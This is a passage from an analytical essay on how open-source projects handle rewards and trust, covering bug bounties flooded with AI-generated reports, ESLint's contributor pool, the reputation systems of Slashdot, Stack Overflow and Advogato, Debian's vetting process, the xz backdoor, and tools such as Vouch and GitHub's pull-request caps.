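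Google runs its own scheme, which pays people for reporting flaws in the open-source software it publishes, such as the programming language Go. In March 2026 it tried to keep the rewards but narrow the conditions for earning them. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) describes the change as a ban on AI-generated submissions. Google's own statement, quoted in the article, is milder. In it, Google asks for "higher-quality proof" so that staff can concentrate on the most critical threats. Google complained that many AI-generated reports included an invented way to trigger the flaw or described bugs with little effect on security.

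The stricter conditions did not solve the problem. Google stopped accepting new reports of flaws in its open-source products after 1 October, though it is still processing earlier ones. It blamed a sharp rise in automated submissions, and TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) reports that the "vast majority" were invalid. The company had spent much of the year promoting AI as a way to find bugs, as Keverenge notes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026). Google still accepts reports of supply-chain flaws, which could let an attacker tamper with software before it reaches users, and runs a separate programme that pays for security fixes. It plans to announce the scheme's future in the first quarter of 2027.

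Google's account seems to contradict that of Stenberg, who has found almost no slop since the spring. Google may have kept attracting people who would send anything for a chance of money because it was still paying and curl was not. Two organisations are too few to establish this, and they may also be counting differently. In November Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, treated 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. Under a bounty that pays only for vulnerabilities, 40 of these reports would be invalid, but a maintainer who wants to improve the code would find 41 useful.

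### ESLint pays only for human work

ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, paid outside contributors for several years and ran into a different problem. From 2022 the project set aside $1,000 a month, and later 10% of its monthly income, for people outside the team who had made a substantial contribution. Pull requests, documentation and answering questions in the project's chat all counted. The team thought it unfair to pay its own members for pull requests and pay outsiders nothing.

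ESLint paid contributors $51,180 from its contributor pool between 2022 and 2025, almost half of it in 2025, according to *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026) by the project's creator, Nicholas Zakas. Most first-time contributors didn't know about the payments, so the money probably did little to attract them. But it brought people back, and some of them eventually joined the team as maintainers, which is an excellent result by the standards of this history.

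AI-generated contributions became common in 2025. The ESLint team was happy to accept them but decided not to pay for them, reasoning that telling a model to fix something doesn't require spending much time learning how ESLint works. This was reasonable given what the money was for, but it made payment depend on how a person had written the code, which nobody could tell from reading it.

The project asked contributors to disclose their use of AI, and some did. The team then examined pull requests more closely for signs of AI, but these became harder to spot as models improved. Finally, outsiders whom Zakas calls "AI monitors" began accusing contributors in public, searching the monthly payment reports for suspects and privately warning Zakas about particular accounts. He writes that all this "took the joy out of the contributor pool". The team closed the pool on 13 November 2026. Zakas says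 explicitly that the growing expense was not the reason.

ESLint's pool failed because contributors who disclosed their use of AI lost money, while those who hid it got paid unless somebody caught them. Zakas never complains that the AI-generated work was bad. He says it remains to be seen whether people who contribute through AI will become as dedicated as earlier team members.

### Removing, narrowing or handing over the decision

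Lerner and Tirole's sum helps to explain why these changes had such different results. Someone who cares only about the reward will submit work whenever

p × R > c

where p is the chance that the submission earns the reward, R is the value of the reward and c is the cost of producing the submission.

At curl's average payment of about $1,220, even a 15% chance of success gives a reporter an expected reward of only $183. If writing the report by hand takes ten hours and she values her time at $20 an hour, c is $200, so she won't bother. If a chatbot lets her produce it in 15 minutes, c falls to $5, and a 1 in 200 chance is enough to make it worthwhile. Few programmes could reject bad reports reliably enough to make them not worth submitting.

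Removing the reward sets the cash part of R to zero. This deters people who come only for the money, however easy submissions become, and takes almost no work to administer. It also removes any benefits the money brought. Curl seems to have lost little, because people kept reporting flaws without pay, but ESLint gave up a reward that had helped it find new team members.

Narrowing the reward keeps R for the work that the organiser wants and is meant to reduce p for everything else. That requires a condition the organiser can check easily. ESLint's condition, that a human had written the code, became impossible to check. Google's demand for proof was more promising, because a reviewer can run a demonstration to see whether it works, and because producing one used to take a reporter considerable effort, which raised c. According to Stenberg, however, a reporter can now get a working demonstration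 from an AI model with a prompt or two. This may be why Google's stricter conditions did not last long, though the company has not said why.

An organiser could also raise c directly by charging people to submit. Stenberg has resisted suggestions that curl do this, because international payments and refunds would create extra work and a fee would keep out some people who had found genuine flaws. He has not ruled out charging in the future.

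Letting maintainers decide which contributions earn a reward helps only when someone else is offering the reward. In Hacktoberfest, an outside company offered a prize for work on other people's projects without giving those projects a say. Once the prize required a maintainer's approval, spam earned nothing. This added no extra checking, since maintainers already decided which pull requests to merge. At curl, Google and ESLint, the people who ran the project already decided who got paid, but they ran out of time to make those decisions.

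### Credit that no project can withdraw

The most common reward for contributing comes from outside the project. Neil Alexander (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, calls successful contributions "a kind of currency". GitHub displays contributors' pictures on the project's page, announces their activity to their followers and fills in the contribution graph on their profiles. Recruiters and hiring managers look at these when choosing candidates.

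Alexander, who maintains an open-source project, recently received three pull requests from an account that had been almost inactive since late 2018. They corrected spelling and grammar in code comments, which don't affect how the program runs. Anthropic's model Claude had made the changes and credited itself as co-author. The corrections were right and harmless, but Alexander could not see why anyone would choose them over the project's other open problems, and concluded that "these contributions weren't about our project at all". He closed all three without comment. He admits that this may have been unreasonable. He was guessing at the contributor's motive, and a nervous beginner might also start with spelling mistakes.

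Curl could end its bounty because curl was offering it, but a maintainer can't abolish CV credit, because GitHub displays the record and employers decide what it is worth. She can refuse trivial pull requests, as Alexander does, but GitHub's contribution graph counts a pull request when somebody opens it, so even a rejected one can show up there. The contributor can also ask Claude for a list of other projects and try again. Refusing unwanted work at one project therefore sends some of it to others without reducing the reward.

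Security reports carry a similar kind of credit. A confirmed vulnerability normally gets an entry in CVE, the international catalogue of known security flaws, and the entry names the person who found it. Alexander now declines to issue entries for some minor flaws. But reporters can appeal a project's refusal, as one did when curl declined to issue an entry for an obscure bug. MITRE, which handled the appeal, asked curl to justify its decision three times between February and June 2026 before ruling in the project's favour. Stenberg chose not to speculate about why the entry mattered so much to the reporter. By then, curl had stopped paying for new reports.

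GitHub could make the record less tempting for everyone, as it did when it removed the streak counters. Employers could do more by looking for rank within a project, which was associated with higher pay at Apache. People would then have little reason to collect green squares. Employers may eventually stop valuing busy profiles, since anyone can generate them, but honest beginners would then get no credit for theirs either.

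## How do reputation systems decide whom to trust?

A maintainer who has never met a contributor has to judge her by her record. Other online communities do the same when they decide who may vote, edit or publish, but they differ in who creates the record. On the news site Slashdot, randomly chosen readers rate comments. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, users vote on the answers. Members of Advogato, a site for free-software developers, certified each other by name. Debian, a volunteer project that assembles a complete Linux system, examines each applicant.

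### Slashdot gives many people a little power

Slashdot's readers can comment on each news story, anonymously if they like. Its founder, Rob Malda, and the other editors deleted the worst comments until they could no longer keep up. Malda, writing as CmdrTaco (1999), recalls in *Slashdot Moderation* that he recruited about 25 helpers and then 400 more people, whose comments the first group had rated highly. Several dozen of the 400 immediately abused their power and lost it. Malda could watch 25 people but not 400, so he gave each moderator less power and eventually opened the job to most regular readers.

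The resulting system works like this:

1. Every comment has a score from −1 to 5. Anonymous comments start at 0 and those from logged-in users normally start at 1.
2. Every half hour the software gives tokens to some eligible readers. They must be logged in, visit about as often as the average reader and have an account that is not among the newest few thousand.
3. A reader who collects enough tokens becomes a moderator and gets five points. Each point raises or lowers one comment by one, with a label such as "Insightful" or "Flamebait".
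4. Unused points expire after three days, so that moderators can't save them for a story they feel strongly about. Moderators also can't post in a discussion they have moderated.
5. Each user has a running total called karma, which rises when moderators promote her comments and falls when they demote them. Users with high karma start at 2. Those with negative karma cannot moderate.
6. Other users review a random selection of the moderators' decisions and rate each as fair or unfair, which can change the moderator's own karma. This is called metamoderation, and Slashdot's *Moderation and Metamoderation* opens it to the oldest 92.5% of accounts.

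The software behind Slashdot also limits karma, by default to between −25 and 50, according to O'Reilly's *Moderation Configuration Variables*. A user needs more than 25 to get the bonus point. Because of the upper limit, years of good comments can't make up for a long run of bad ones.

Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, analysed two months of Slashdot logs from the summer of 2003, covering 489,948 comments, 293,608 moderations and almost 1.6 million metamoderations. About 24,000 people moderated, typically seven times each. Metamoderators agreed with 92% of the moderation decisions they reviewed, including 94% of promotions but only 77% of demotions. They disagreed with more than half of a moderator's decisions in only 453 cases, about 2% of moderators. Thousands of strangers therefore seem to have applied roughly the same standard, although metamoderators saw the original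 verdict before giving their own, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

But moderators were often late. Half of the comments on a typical story arrived within 174 minutes, but more than 40% of the comments that reached a score of 4 took longer than that to do so. Moderators also left many mistakes uncorrected. Among decisions that at least two-thirds of metamoderators considered unfair, other moderators reversed only 34% of promotions and 40% of demotions.

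A comment's starting score had a lasting effect:

| Starting score | Share that received any moderation | Share that finished at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 25% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 29% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 30% | 10.8% |

Lampe and Resnick found that a comment that started one point higher finished about 1.08 points higher, so moderators did not, on average, remove the head start. This held after they controlled for comment length, position in the discussion and karma, which matters because people with high karma may simply write better comments.

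One likely reason is that Slashdot's default settings hid replies with scores below 4, and moderators could read with the same settings as everyone else. Moderators reversed 57% of unfair demotions when the comment stood at 4, but only 25% when it stood at −1. As further evidence, Lampe and Resnick write that comments with higher starting scores received their first moderation sooner, but their own figures show the opposite, with a median of 108 minutes for comments that started at 2 and 37 minutes for those that started at −1.

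Slashdot karma could be quick to earn. In TurnKey Linux's *An experiment*, a user describes writing seven comments to suit the moderators' habits. Six scored 5 and the other scored 4, and his karma rose from neutral to excellent, the top level, in 48 hours. This was only one person's trial, but it suggests that people can learn what a scoring system rewards without becoming more trustworthy.

### Stack Overflow turns points into rights

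Stack Overflow users earn points when others find their posts useful. An upvote on an answer has long earned its author 10 points, and the author gets 15 more if the person who asked the question accepts the answer. A downvote takes away 2 points. Users gain rights as they accumulate points, which, unlike Slashdot's moderation points, don't expire.

| Right | Points required |
|---|---|
| Comment on any post | None since October 2025 (previously 50) |
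| Use public chat | None since early 2026 (previously 20) |
| Vote up | 15 |
| Vote down | 125 |
| Create a new tag | 1,500 |
| Edit other people's posts without review | 2,000 |
| Vote to close or reopen a question | 3,000 |
| See deleted posts and use moderator tools | 10,000 |
| Vote to delete poorly rated answers | 20,000 |

The thresholds from 1,500 upwards come from an undated users' guide on Meta Stack Exchange, the discussion site for Stack Overflow and its sister sites. The voting thresholds now matter less. Stack Overflow (2025) announced in November that it had introduced "free votes" for people who had not yet earned the right to vote normally.

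The system takes little extra effort to run because people vote while they are looking for answers. But it rewards people for writing useful answers with rights that require a different ability, such as judging which questions the site should accept. Someone who writes a single clear answer to a common beginner's question might collect 300 upvotes over the years, worth 3,000 points. Those points let her vote to close other people's questions, although she may never have thought about what the site should accept. Fogel's committers look for this kind of judgement before they give a newcomer access to the code.

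Stack Overflow also awards badges for particular achievements, and these raise a different problem, because people may change their behaviour to earn them. Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013), in *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, modelled a user who has a preferred mix of activities, on and off the site. At each step she chooses her next activity to maximise

value of badges already held + expected future value − cost of departing from her preferred mix

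In the model, a user shifts towards whatever a badge rewards, more strongly as she gets closer to earning it, and returns to her usual behavior once she has it. In simulations, the most effective thresholds were surprisingly high. For an action a user would otherwise take about five times before leaving the site, the best badge required taking it 75 times.

Anderson and colleagues compared these predictions with Stack Overflow's records from July 2008 to December 2010. For the Civic Duty badge, given for 300 votes, and the Electorate badge, given for 600 votes on questions, they lined up users' activity by the day they earned the badge. Voting rose substantially before that day and returned almost immediately afterward to near its usual level. People approaching the Electorate badge also voted less on answers, which suggests they were moving some effort to questions.

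Part of this pattern turned out to be an illusion. Suppose someone votes 20 times a day on a random half of her days and not at all on the others. She averages ten votes a day, but she must cast her 600th vote, which earns the badge, on a 20-vote day. If researchers line up thousands of people like her by the day they earned the badge, they will find a peak on that day even though nobody tried harder.

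*The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues, 2020) applies a model that allows for this to 6,916 people who earned the Electorate badge between January 2017 and April 2019. Question votes were a good test because casting them earns no points. About 20% of these users voted much more before they got the badge, and most of that group almost stopped afterwards. More than 40% showed no response. In a separate survey of 70 active users, 24% named badges as a motive.

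For many people, a count of votes records what they would have done anyway, but for about one in five it partly records the pursuit of a badge, much as GitHub's streak counters did. Nobody can tell from a single profile which kind of count they are looking at.

### Advogato limits how far trust can spread

Raph Levien launched Advogato in November 1999 to test a way for members to decide who belonged to the community. Members could certify each other as Apprentices, Journeyers or Masters of free software, and only people the system accepted could post articles and comments. A newer tool, Vouch, has revived the idea of having members vouch for newcomers.

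A system that accepts anyone certified by an existing member is vulnerable to a Sybil attack, in which someone creates many false accounts to gain trust or influence. An attacker who fooled a single member could then create a thousand accounts, have them certify one another and get them all in.

Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, had already used the mathematics of network flow, which can describe water in pipes, to check the ownership of encryption keys. Advogato applied a version of it to people. Levien (2004), in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, and Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*, describe the procedure:

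1. The site's operator chooses a few "seed" accounts that he trusts.
2. Every other account gets a capacity that depends on how many certificates separate it from the seed. Ruderman gives Advogato's capacities as 800 for the seed, 200 for accounts one or two steps away, 50 at three steps, and less beyond that.
3. Trust flows from the seed along the certificates. An account with capacity *c* uses one unit for its own acceptance and can pass on at most *c* − 1.
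4. The software finds the largest possible flow, which is also the largest number of accounts that can each receive a unit, and accepts those accounts.

To calculate this, the software splits each account into an entrance and an exit. A link of capacity *c* − 1 joins the two, and a link of capacity 1 runs from the entrance to a common drain. Each certificate is a link of unlimited capacity from one account's exit to another's entrance. The software repeats the calculation for each rank, ignoring certificates for lower ranks.

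In a small example, the seed has a capacity of 20 and certifies two honest members, Ann and Bob:

| Account | Certified by | Steps from the seed | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Seed | 1 | 5 |
| Bob | Seed | 1 | 5 |
| Cleo and Dev (honest) | Ann | 2 | 3 each |
| Fay (honest) | Bob | 2 | 3 |
| Mal (false) | Bob, by mistake | 2 | 3 |
| 1,000 more false accounts | Mal | 3 | 1 each |

Bob receives five units of trust. He uses one, passes one to Fay and three to Mal. Mal uses one and has two left for the thousand accounts that rely on him for trust, so the site admits three false accounts, including Mal's. If the attacker creates a million accounts instead, the site still admits three.

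The attacker can do better by getting Bob to certify more false accounts, but Bob can never pass on more than four units. If Ann is deceived as well, the limit rises to eight. In general,

number of false accounts admitted ≤ sum of (*c* − 1) over all deceived members

Trust can reach the attacker's accounts only through an honest person who has certified one of them, and each account needs a whole unit of trust to be accepted. Certificates among the false accounts create no new trust. Without a seed, an attacker could copy the entire network of members and certificates, and no calculation could tell the copy from the original.

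The limit is less reassuring when attackers can choose whom to deceive. An account close to the seed can admit far more false accounts than a distant one, though Ruderman saw little reason to think its owner would be correspondingly harder to fool. He also found that an attacker can raise the limit during the attack. Suppose he deceives one member with a capacity of 400 and 400 distant members with a capacity of 1. The formula initially allows 399 false accounts. The attacker then gets the important member to certify a false account, which certifies the 400 others. They are now much closer to the seed, so their capacities rise to 25 and the limit becomes

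400 × 24 + 399 = 9,999

This is an upper limit, because the trust still has to reach those 400 people and the important member can pass on only 399 units of it. When Ruderman described the attack in his blog post *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, a reader, Matt Brubeck, objected that the result depended on how one interpreted the attack model.

Advogato's members could be deceived. Somebody registered the name "rms", the initials by which programmers know Richard Stallman, and 288 members certified the impostor as a Master. One of them had guessed the account was fake but thought the real Stallman deserved the compliment. Ruderman also notes that members felt pressure to overrate their friends, and that Advogato used certificates to choose which diaries to show people, which encouraged members to certify good diarists.

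Levien reported an "extremely low level" of spam and trolling after about 18 months, when the site had over 1,000 active accounts. He called this strong anecdotal evidence that the method worked. It is hard to know how much the mathematics contributed, because attackers had little to gain from a small site for programmers.

### Why newcomers have to pay

Slashdot, Stack Overflow and Advogato all treated new accounts worse than old ones. Slashdot barred new accounts from moderating, Stack Overflow made them earn basic rights, and Advogato ignored them until somebody vouched for them. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) argues that communities have little choice but to treat newcomers this way when anyone can get a new name for free.

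One model of reputation is a game in which players repeatedly meet at random. In each meeting, both do well if they cooperate, but either can gain at the other's expense by cheating. When names are permanent, players can punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate with him in later rounds. But if players can change names whenever they like, a cheat can return as a newcomer, and players who cooperate with every newcomer end up rewarding cheats.

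The solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built a reputation. Write *G* for what someone gains by cheating once, and *D* for what it costs to start again under a new name. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

*D* ≥ *G*

Honest newcomers also have to do the initial work *D*. Suppose 100 people join a community, and five of them would cheat for a gain worth ten hours of work. To deter those five, the community has to require at least ten hours of work from everyone. At ten hours each, that is 1,000 hours in total, of which honest people do 950.

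Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers are distrusted at first. The proof covers a simplified game, and real communities have information that the model omits, such as the quality of a newcomer's first patch. Still, it shows that distrusting strangers can be a reasonable response to free accounts even if nearly all strangers are honest.

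One alternative they considered was an entry fee, which would let a community trust newcomers from the start but exclude people who can't afford it or expect to gain little from joining. Stenberg raised a similar objection to charging people who submit security reports to curl. The other alternative was for a trusted authority to give each person one free pseudonym that she can't replace, so that she could remain anonymous but would keep her record.

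Stack Overflow has recently reduced its dues for newcomers. *A new look for comments* (2025) announced that all registered users could comment, and the February 2026 update announced the same for chat (Stack Overflow, 2026). The company has said that newcomers often find the reputation system intimidating or frustrating, and it hopes that early participation will bring them back. At about the same time, it strengthened its system for reporting bad comments and added software that catches repetitive spam. In Friedman and Resnick's terms, it reduced *D* and tried to reduce *G*, since spammers gain very little from spam that disappears immediately.

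### Debian checks who people are

Debian has more to lose from a dishonest member than a discussion site has. Its developers can upload software that users' computers install with full administrative rights, so a single malicious upload could do enormous damage. By 1999 the project had grown to several hundred members, many of whom had never met, and some worried that it was admitting people without knowing enough about them. Debian stopped accepting new maintainers that year. It reopened in 2000 with a formal process, whose main steps have stayed much the same:

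1. An existing developer who knows the applicant's work, called the advocate, recommends her.
2. A developer meets her in person, checks an official identity document and signs her cryptographic key. She will later use this key to sign her uploads, so that Debian can trace each of them to her.
3. A volunteer called the application manager questions her about Debian's principles and procedures, usually by email.
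4. The application manager tests her skills, often by examining packages she has prepared.
5. Other volunteers read the report and decide whether to admit her.

Debian's identity check makes it hard for someone expelled for misbehaving to return under a new name, because a new email address isn't enough. An advocate vouches for each applicant, as a certificate does on Advogato, but Debian volunteers also ask about the applicant's principles and test her skills directly. Stack Overflow infers both from votes.

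Siobhán O'Mahony and Fabrizio Ferraro's *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (2007) traces how Debian's members created formal positions of authority but limited them by democratic means. The members' idea of a good leader gradually widened from technical skill to include building the organisation. In related research, O'Mahony and Ferraro studied the network of developers who had met to sign one another's keys. They found that people at its centre were more likely to become gatekeepers for new members, even after allowing for how much work they had done. In-person checks favour people who can travel to conferences or live near other developers.

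They are also slow. Each application takes several volunteers hours to review, and many applicants have waited months for a decision. In 2007 Debian reduced the burden by creating a lesser status, Debian Maintainer, for people who need to upload only particular packages. The idea is the same as Fogel's partial commit rights.

### The xz backdoor

In 2024 an attacker who had patiently built a good record as a contributor nearly gained secret access to servers around the world through xz, a compression program whose code is on almost every Linux system. A single volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained xz for most of its history.

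Someone using the name Jia Tan sent the xz project a small, harmless patch in October 2021, and many useful ones followed. In the spring of 2022, several otherwise unknown accounts complained on the mailing list about how slowly Collin was working and pressed him to appoint another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby, and said Jia Tan might take on a larger role. By the end of 2022, about 14 months after the first patch, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Jia Tan published a release.

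In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor. On certain Linux systems, the backdoor let whoever held a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a server remotely. Jia Tan had hidden the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated the code was only in the packaged release, not in the public repository where developers would normally read the code.

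Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He investigated and published what he found on 29 March 2024. The compromised versions had reached test editions of several Linux systems, including Debian's, but not the stable editions that most servers run. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The accounts that pressured Collin probably belonged to the same operation.

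Jia Tan would have done well under Slashdot's rules, since most of the early patches deserved a good rating. But even with excellent karma, a Slashdot user's comments start only one point higher, and the user occasionally gets five points for rating other comments. Jia Tan gained the power to publish releases alone. Projects can limit one person's power, as Slashdot does, by requiring a second person to approve each release. For xz, that would have meant finding another qualified volunteer, and Collin had needed Jia Tan because there wasn't one.

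Stack Overflow's thresholds would have offered less protection. Jia Tan's useful work would have earned enough points to unlock one privilege after another, and a point total doesn't show whether someone intends to misuse the last one. Higher thresholds would have meant a longer wait, which deters a spammer much more than it deters someone prepared to spend two years on a single attack.

Advogato's limit would not have stopped Jia Tan either, because it restricts the number of false accounts and this attack needed only one with real power. Collin could have certified Jia Tan in good faith as a capable programmer. But the method might have helped against the accounts whose complaints on the open mailing list could make a tired volunteer feel that his users had lost patience with him. Those accounts had no history in the project and nobody had vouched for them, so they couldn't have posted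 on Advogato.

Of the four designs, Debian's would have been the hardest for Jia Tan to get through. An applicant has to meet a developer in person and show an identity document. A well-funded organisation could have sent someone with convincing papers, but it would have taken a risk and left witnesses. Jia Tan would probably have passed the other steps, because Collin would have been a sincere advocate and Jia Tan's record was full of competent work. Debian still put the compromised xz into its test editions because it vets its own developers but not the people who write the thousands of outside programs they package.

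Probability theory can make the value of a record more precise. By Bayes' rule,

odds of honesty after seeing the record = odds before × P(record if honest) / P(record if dishonest)

Suppose half of honest newcomers would go on to make 20 good contributions, but only one in a hundred careless or opportunistic ones would. A record of 20 good contributions then multiplies the odds that a newcomer is honest, rather than careless or opportunistic, by 50. But a patient attacker will make all 20 because the plan depends on it, so the same record halves the odds that a newcomer is honest rather than a patient attacker. A salaried attacker may be more dependable than honest volunteers, who get bored or change jobs.

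Attackers who patiently build a good record are so rare that maintainers are still right to trust most people who have one. A long record is good evidence that someone can do the work, knows the project's customs and persists through dull tasks. But there is little to gain from cheating on small patches, so the record is poor evidence of how that person will act with much more power. AI tools also weaken the evidence of skill and persistence, because an agent can now write many of the small, useful fixes that newcomers use to build a reputation.

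Lasse Collin, the maintainer of XZ Utils, had no obvious reason to distrust Jia Tan, who had helped him for more than two years. Andres Freund caught the backdoor Jia Tan had added to the software because he was measuring how long it took to log in, which didn't require him to assess anyone's reputation.

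## Can trust lists and submission limits hold back AI-generated contributions?

Requiring a recommendation from a trusted member would not have stopped Jia Tan, who had earned one. Maintainers flooded with AI-generated pull requests mostly have an easier problem, because they want to keep out careless strangers who would never spend two years preparing. They gained new tools for this during 2026. Some projects now read only submissions from people they trust, some limit how many submissions each person can have awaiting review, and others refuse code that nobody has agreed to in advance.

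### Vouch

Mitchell Hashimoto, a founder of the software company HashiCorp, released Vouch in February 2026 and first used it in Ghostty, the terminal program he maintains. He wrote in his announcement, "People told me to do something rather than just complain."

Vouch stores its trust list in a text file in the project's own repository. According to the README, the project's introductory document, in a copy kept by ecosyste.ms (2026), each line of the file contains one username. A minus sign before the name means that the project has "denounced" that person, and whoever adds it can give a reason. Anyone missing from the file is unknown. On GitHub, the tool works like this:

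1. When someone opens a pull request, a program looks up the author's name in the file. Bots and people with write access pass automatically.
2. If the author is on the list as vouched for, the pull request stays open.
3. If she is unknown or denounced, the program can close it immediately, before a maintainer has read anything.
4. To admit her, a member of the project writes "vouch" in a comment on an issue she has opened, and the program adds her to the file. Writing "denounce" blocks her.

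By default, anyone with at least the "triage" role, which lets people sort issues but not change code, can vouch or denounce. Hashimoto later let projects name a separate group for this and let organisations keep one list for all their repositories.

A project can also choose a looser setting that admits strangers and blocks only denounced people. This is much weaker because a spammer who is caught can return under a new name, a problem Friedman and Resnick described.

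Advogato's members could certify one another, so the site needed a mathematical limit on false accounts. Vouch normally avoids this problem because contributors on a project's list can't admit anyone else. But Vouch also lets projects share their lists, which brings the problem back. A project that accepts everyone on ten other lists also accepts anyone the least careful of those ten projects let in.

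Sharing trust lists can also turn maintainers' judgments of people they have dealt with into another score. In *Show HN*, the developer rosslazer describes an index that collects Vouch files from across GitHub and gives each user a reputation, counting vouches from projects with many stars more heavily. The next step would be to let Vouch approve people automatically from that index. Contributors could then raise their scores by collecting vouches from other projects, and those projects could make their vouches count more by buying GitHub stars, which people already sell.

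### From disclosure to permission

Ghostty tried milder rules first. In August 2025 it began requiring contributors to disclose AI use. In January 2026 it restricted outsiders' AI-assisted pull requests to issues maintainers had already accepted, and required a person to have tested the result. To enforce either rule, a maintainer still had to open each pull request and work out whether its author had complied.

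Under Vouch, a newcomer to Ghostty starts a discussion in which she explains, in her own words, what she wants to change and why. Suppose 20 strangers apply, reading a request takes two minutes and reviewing a pull request takes half an hour. If the maintainer approves five of them, she spends

20 × 2 + 5 × 30 = 190 minutes

instead of the ten hours she would need to review all 20. The saving depends on her being able to pick the right five from a paragraph each, and a chatbot can write that paragraph as easily as it writes the code.

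Vouch's repository collected 3,024 stars in its first eleven days, which suggests that maintainers wanted such a tool, though people can star a project without using it. The README from that month describes Vouch as experimental and names only Ghostty as a user. Rosslazer's index implies that other projects have since created their own lists. There is much less evidence on how well the lists work. A fair test would compare review hours before and after a project adopted one, and would somehow count the good contributors who saw the rule and never asked to be vouched for.

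Vouch also depends on GitHub's cooperation. In the February version, the program that checks pull requests starts through pull_request_target, a mechanism that can give it access to a project's secrets, such as the passwords for publishing releases. This is dangerous if the program then runs code from a stranger's fork. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that public repositories would block the mechanism from that date unless they explicitly allowed it. Vouch only has to look up a name, but projects using it would still need to allow the mechanism.

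### GitHub's own controls

GitHub added its first controls a week after Hashimoto created Vouch. Since 13 February, maintainers have been able to turn off pull requests, which also hides existing ones, or let only people with write access open them (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026).

A less drastic option followed on 17 June. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) describes a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open in one repository. Anyone who reaches the cap has to withdraw a pull request or wait for a maintainer to deal with one before opening another. Drafts don't count, but pull requests that an AI agent opens for the user do. Maintainers can exempt trusted people without giving them any other rights. In August, GitHub extended the cap to all of an organisation's repositories at once (*Set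 pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

In *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026), dated 29 June, GitHub next introduced a setting that allows only people with write access to open issues. Five weeks later, it exempted people with the triage role, according to *Triage role can bypass issue creation restrictions* (2026).

On 28 October, GitHub began letting maintainers automatically exempt people from the cap if their accounts are old enough or they have had enough pull requests merged in that repository. Either condition is enough, according to Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an article the magazine labels as AI-generated. When GitHub announced the plan earlier, it said the change would spare maintainers from curating bypass lists by hand.

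The exemptions repair a weakness in the cap, which limits how many pull requests are open at once and not how many a person can send:

most pull requests per day = cap ÷ days each one stays open

Without an exemption, a cap of two open pull requests per person can slow a careful contributor far more than a spammer. In the study by Raskin and colleagues, half of the rejected slop was closed within about six hours. At that rate, a spammer who replaces each closed pull request immediately can send about eight a day. A careful contributor whose pull requests wait three weeks for review can send only two in that time.

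Caps also can't stop many people from each sending one bad pull request. Raskin and colleagues found 1,786 flagged pull requests from 1,074 authors. Even a cap of one open pull request would have let through at least one from each author, so it could have blocked at most 712 (40%), unless the authors also had other pull requests open. The number blocked would be lower because some authors spread their submissions over time or across several projects. GitHub acknowledges that the cap doesn't stop someone from opening pull requests across hundreds of repositories, and is exploring controls for that.

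GitHub supports the cap partly because of how it could change contributors' behaviour. A contributor with few slots has to choose which changes to submit, so she judges them before a maintainer does. This seems right for people who care what happens to their work, but someone who has told an agent to keep every slot full makes no such judgment.

GitHub offers testimonials as evidence for the cap. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT writes that the cap has "helped us want to review pull requests again" and that he expects it to help with the backlog. Mike McQuaid says Homebrew can now limit users to a number of pull requests it can handle. Vincent Koc says OpenClaw had been building its own anti-spam bots and is glad to have a ready-made tool. These accounts are credible because they come from people who know the problem, and Tindle's point about morale matters when reviewers are volunteers. But GitHub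 chose whom to quote, and it published no figures on review times, merge rates or how many people hit the cap.

### Whose pull request comes first?

Apache DataFusion, a database query engine, introduced a cap on pull requests after some contributors submitted ten or more in a single day. Lamb (2026), a DataFusion maintainer, explains in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* why he also changed the order in which he reads pull requests.

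Lamb used to give new contributors priority because the project needed people to write code, and teaching them was an investment. Now agents produce far more code than he can review, and he often gets what look like unedited AI replies to his comments within minutes. He learns little from these exchanges and doubts that the contributors learn anything. Established members have often waited weeks for him, and larger improvements to the software have slowed. He admits that this is partly because he tends to start too many things at once.

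He now plans to favour pull requests

- from people who actually use the software
- from earlier contributors
- that other contributors have already approved
- from accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history on other projects.

His preference for users is the most interesting of these because it is based on what contributors know and have at stake. A user can tell whether a change solves a real problem and has a reason to keep working on it until it does.

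To see what such an order achieves, take the earlier worked example, in which a maintainer who picked 20 of 60 pull requests at random found six of the 18 useful ones. Suppose that 15 of the 60 come from actual users and that ten of those are useful. If she reads these first and then picks five of the other 45, she can expect to find

10 + 5 × 8/45 ≈ 11 useful pull requests.

She nearly doubles what the project gains from her time. But a stranger's chance of getting a review falls from one in three to one in nine, and about seven useful pull requests from strangers go unread.

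Lamb concedes that newcomers can't build a track record if nobody reads their work, but he is confident that "motivated contributors will find a way". That may be true of someone who needs DataFusion for her job, but it is less convincing for students. Lamb no longer thinks open source serves them especially well, because AI tools can teach them faster than an overworked maintainer can.

### Agreeing on the change first

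Both the cap and Lamb's order start from a finished pull request. In July 2026, the open-source project behind the AI agent goose moved the decision to an earlier stage. In *Moving to issues as the new PRs*, Osinga (2026) says he thinks the code agents produce is often better than a first-time contributor would write. He objects that an agent makes a series of plausible design choices along the way, and by the time the maintainer has found them, judged them and explained what to change, she could have run her own agent.

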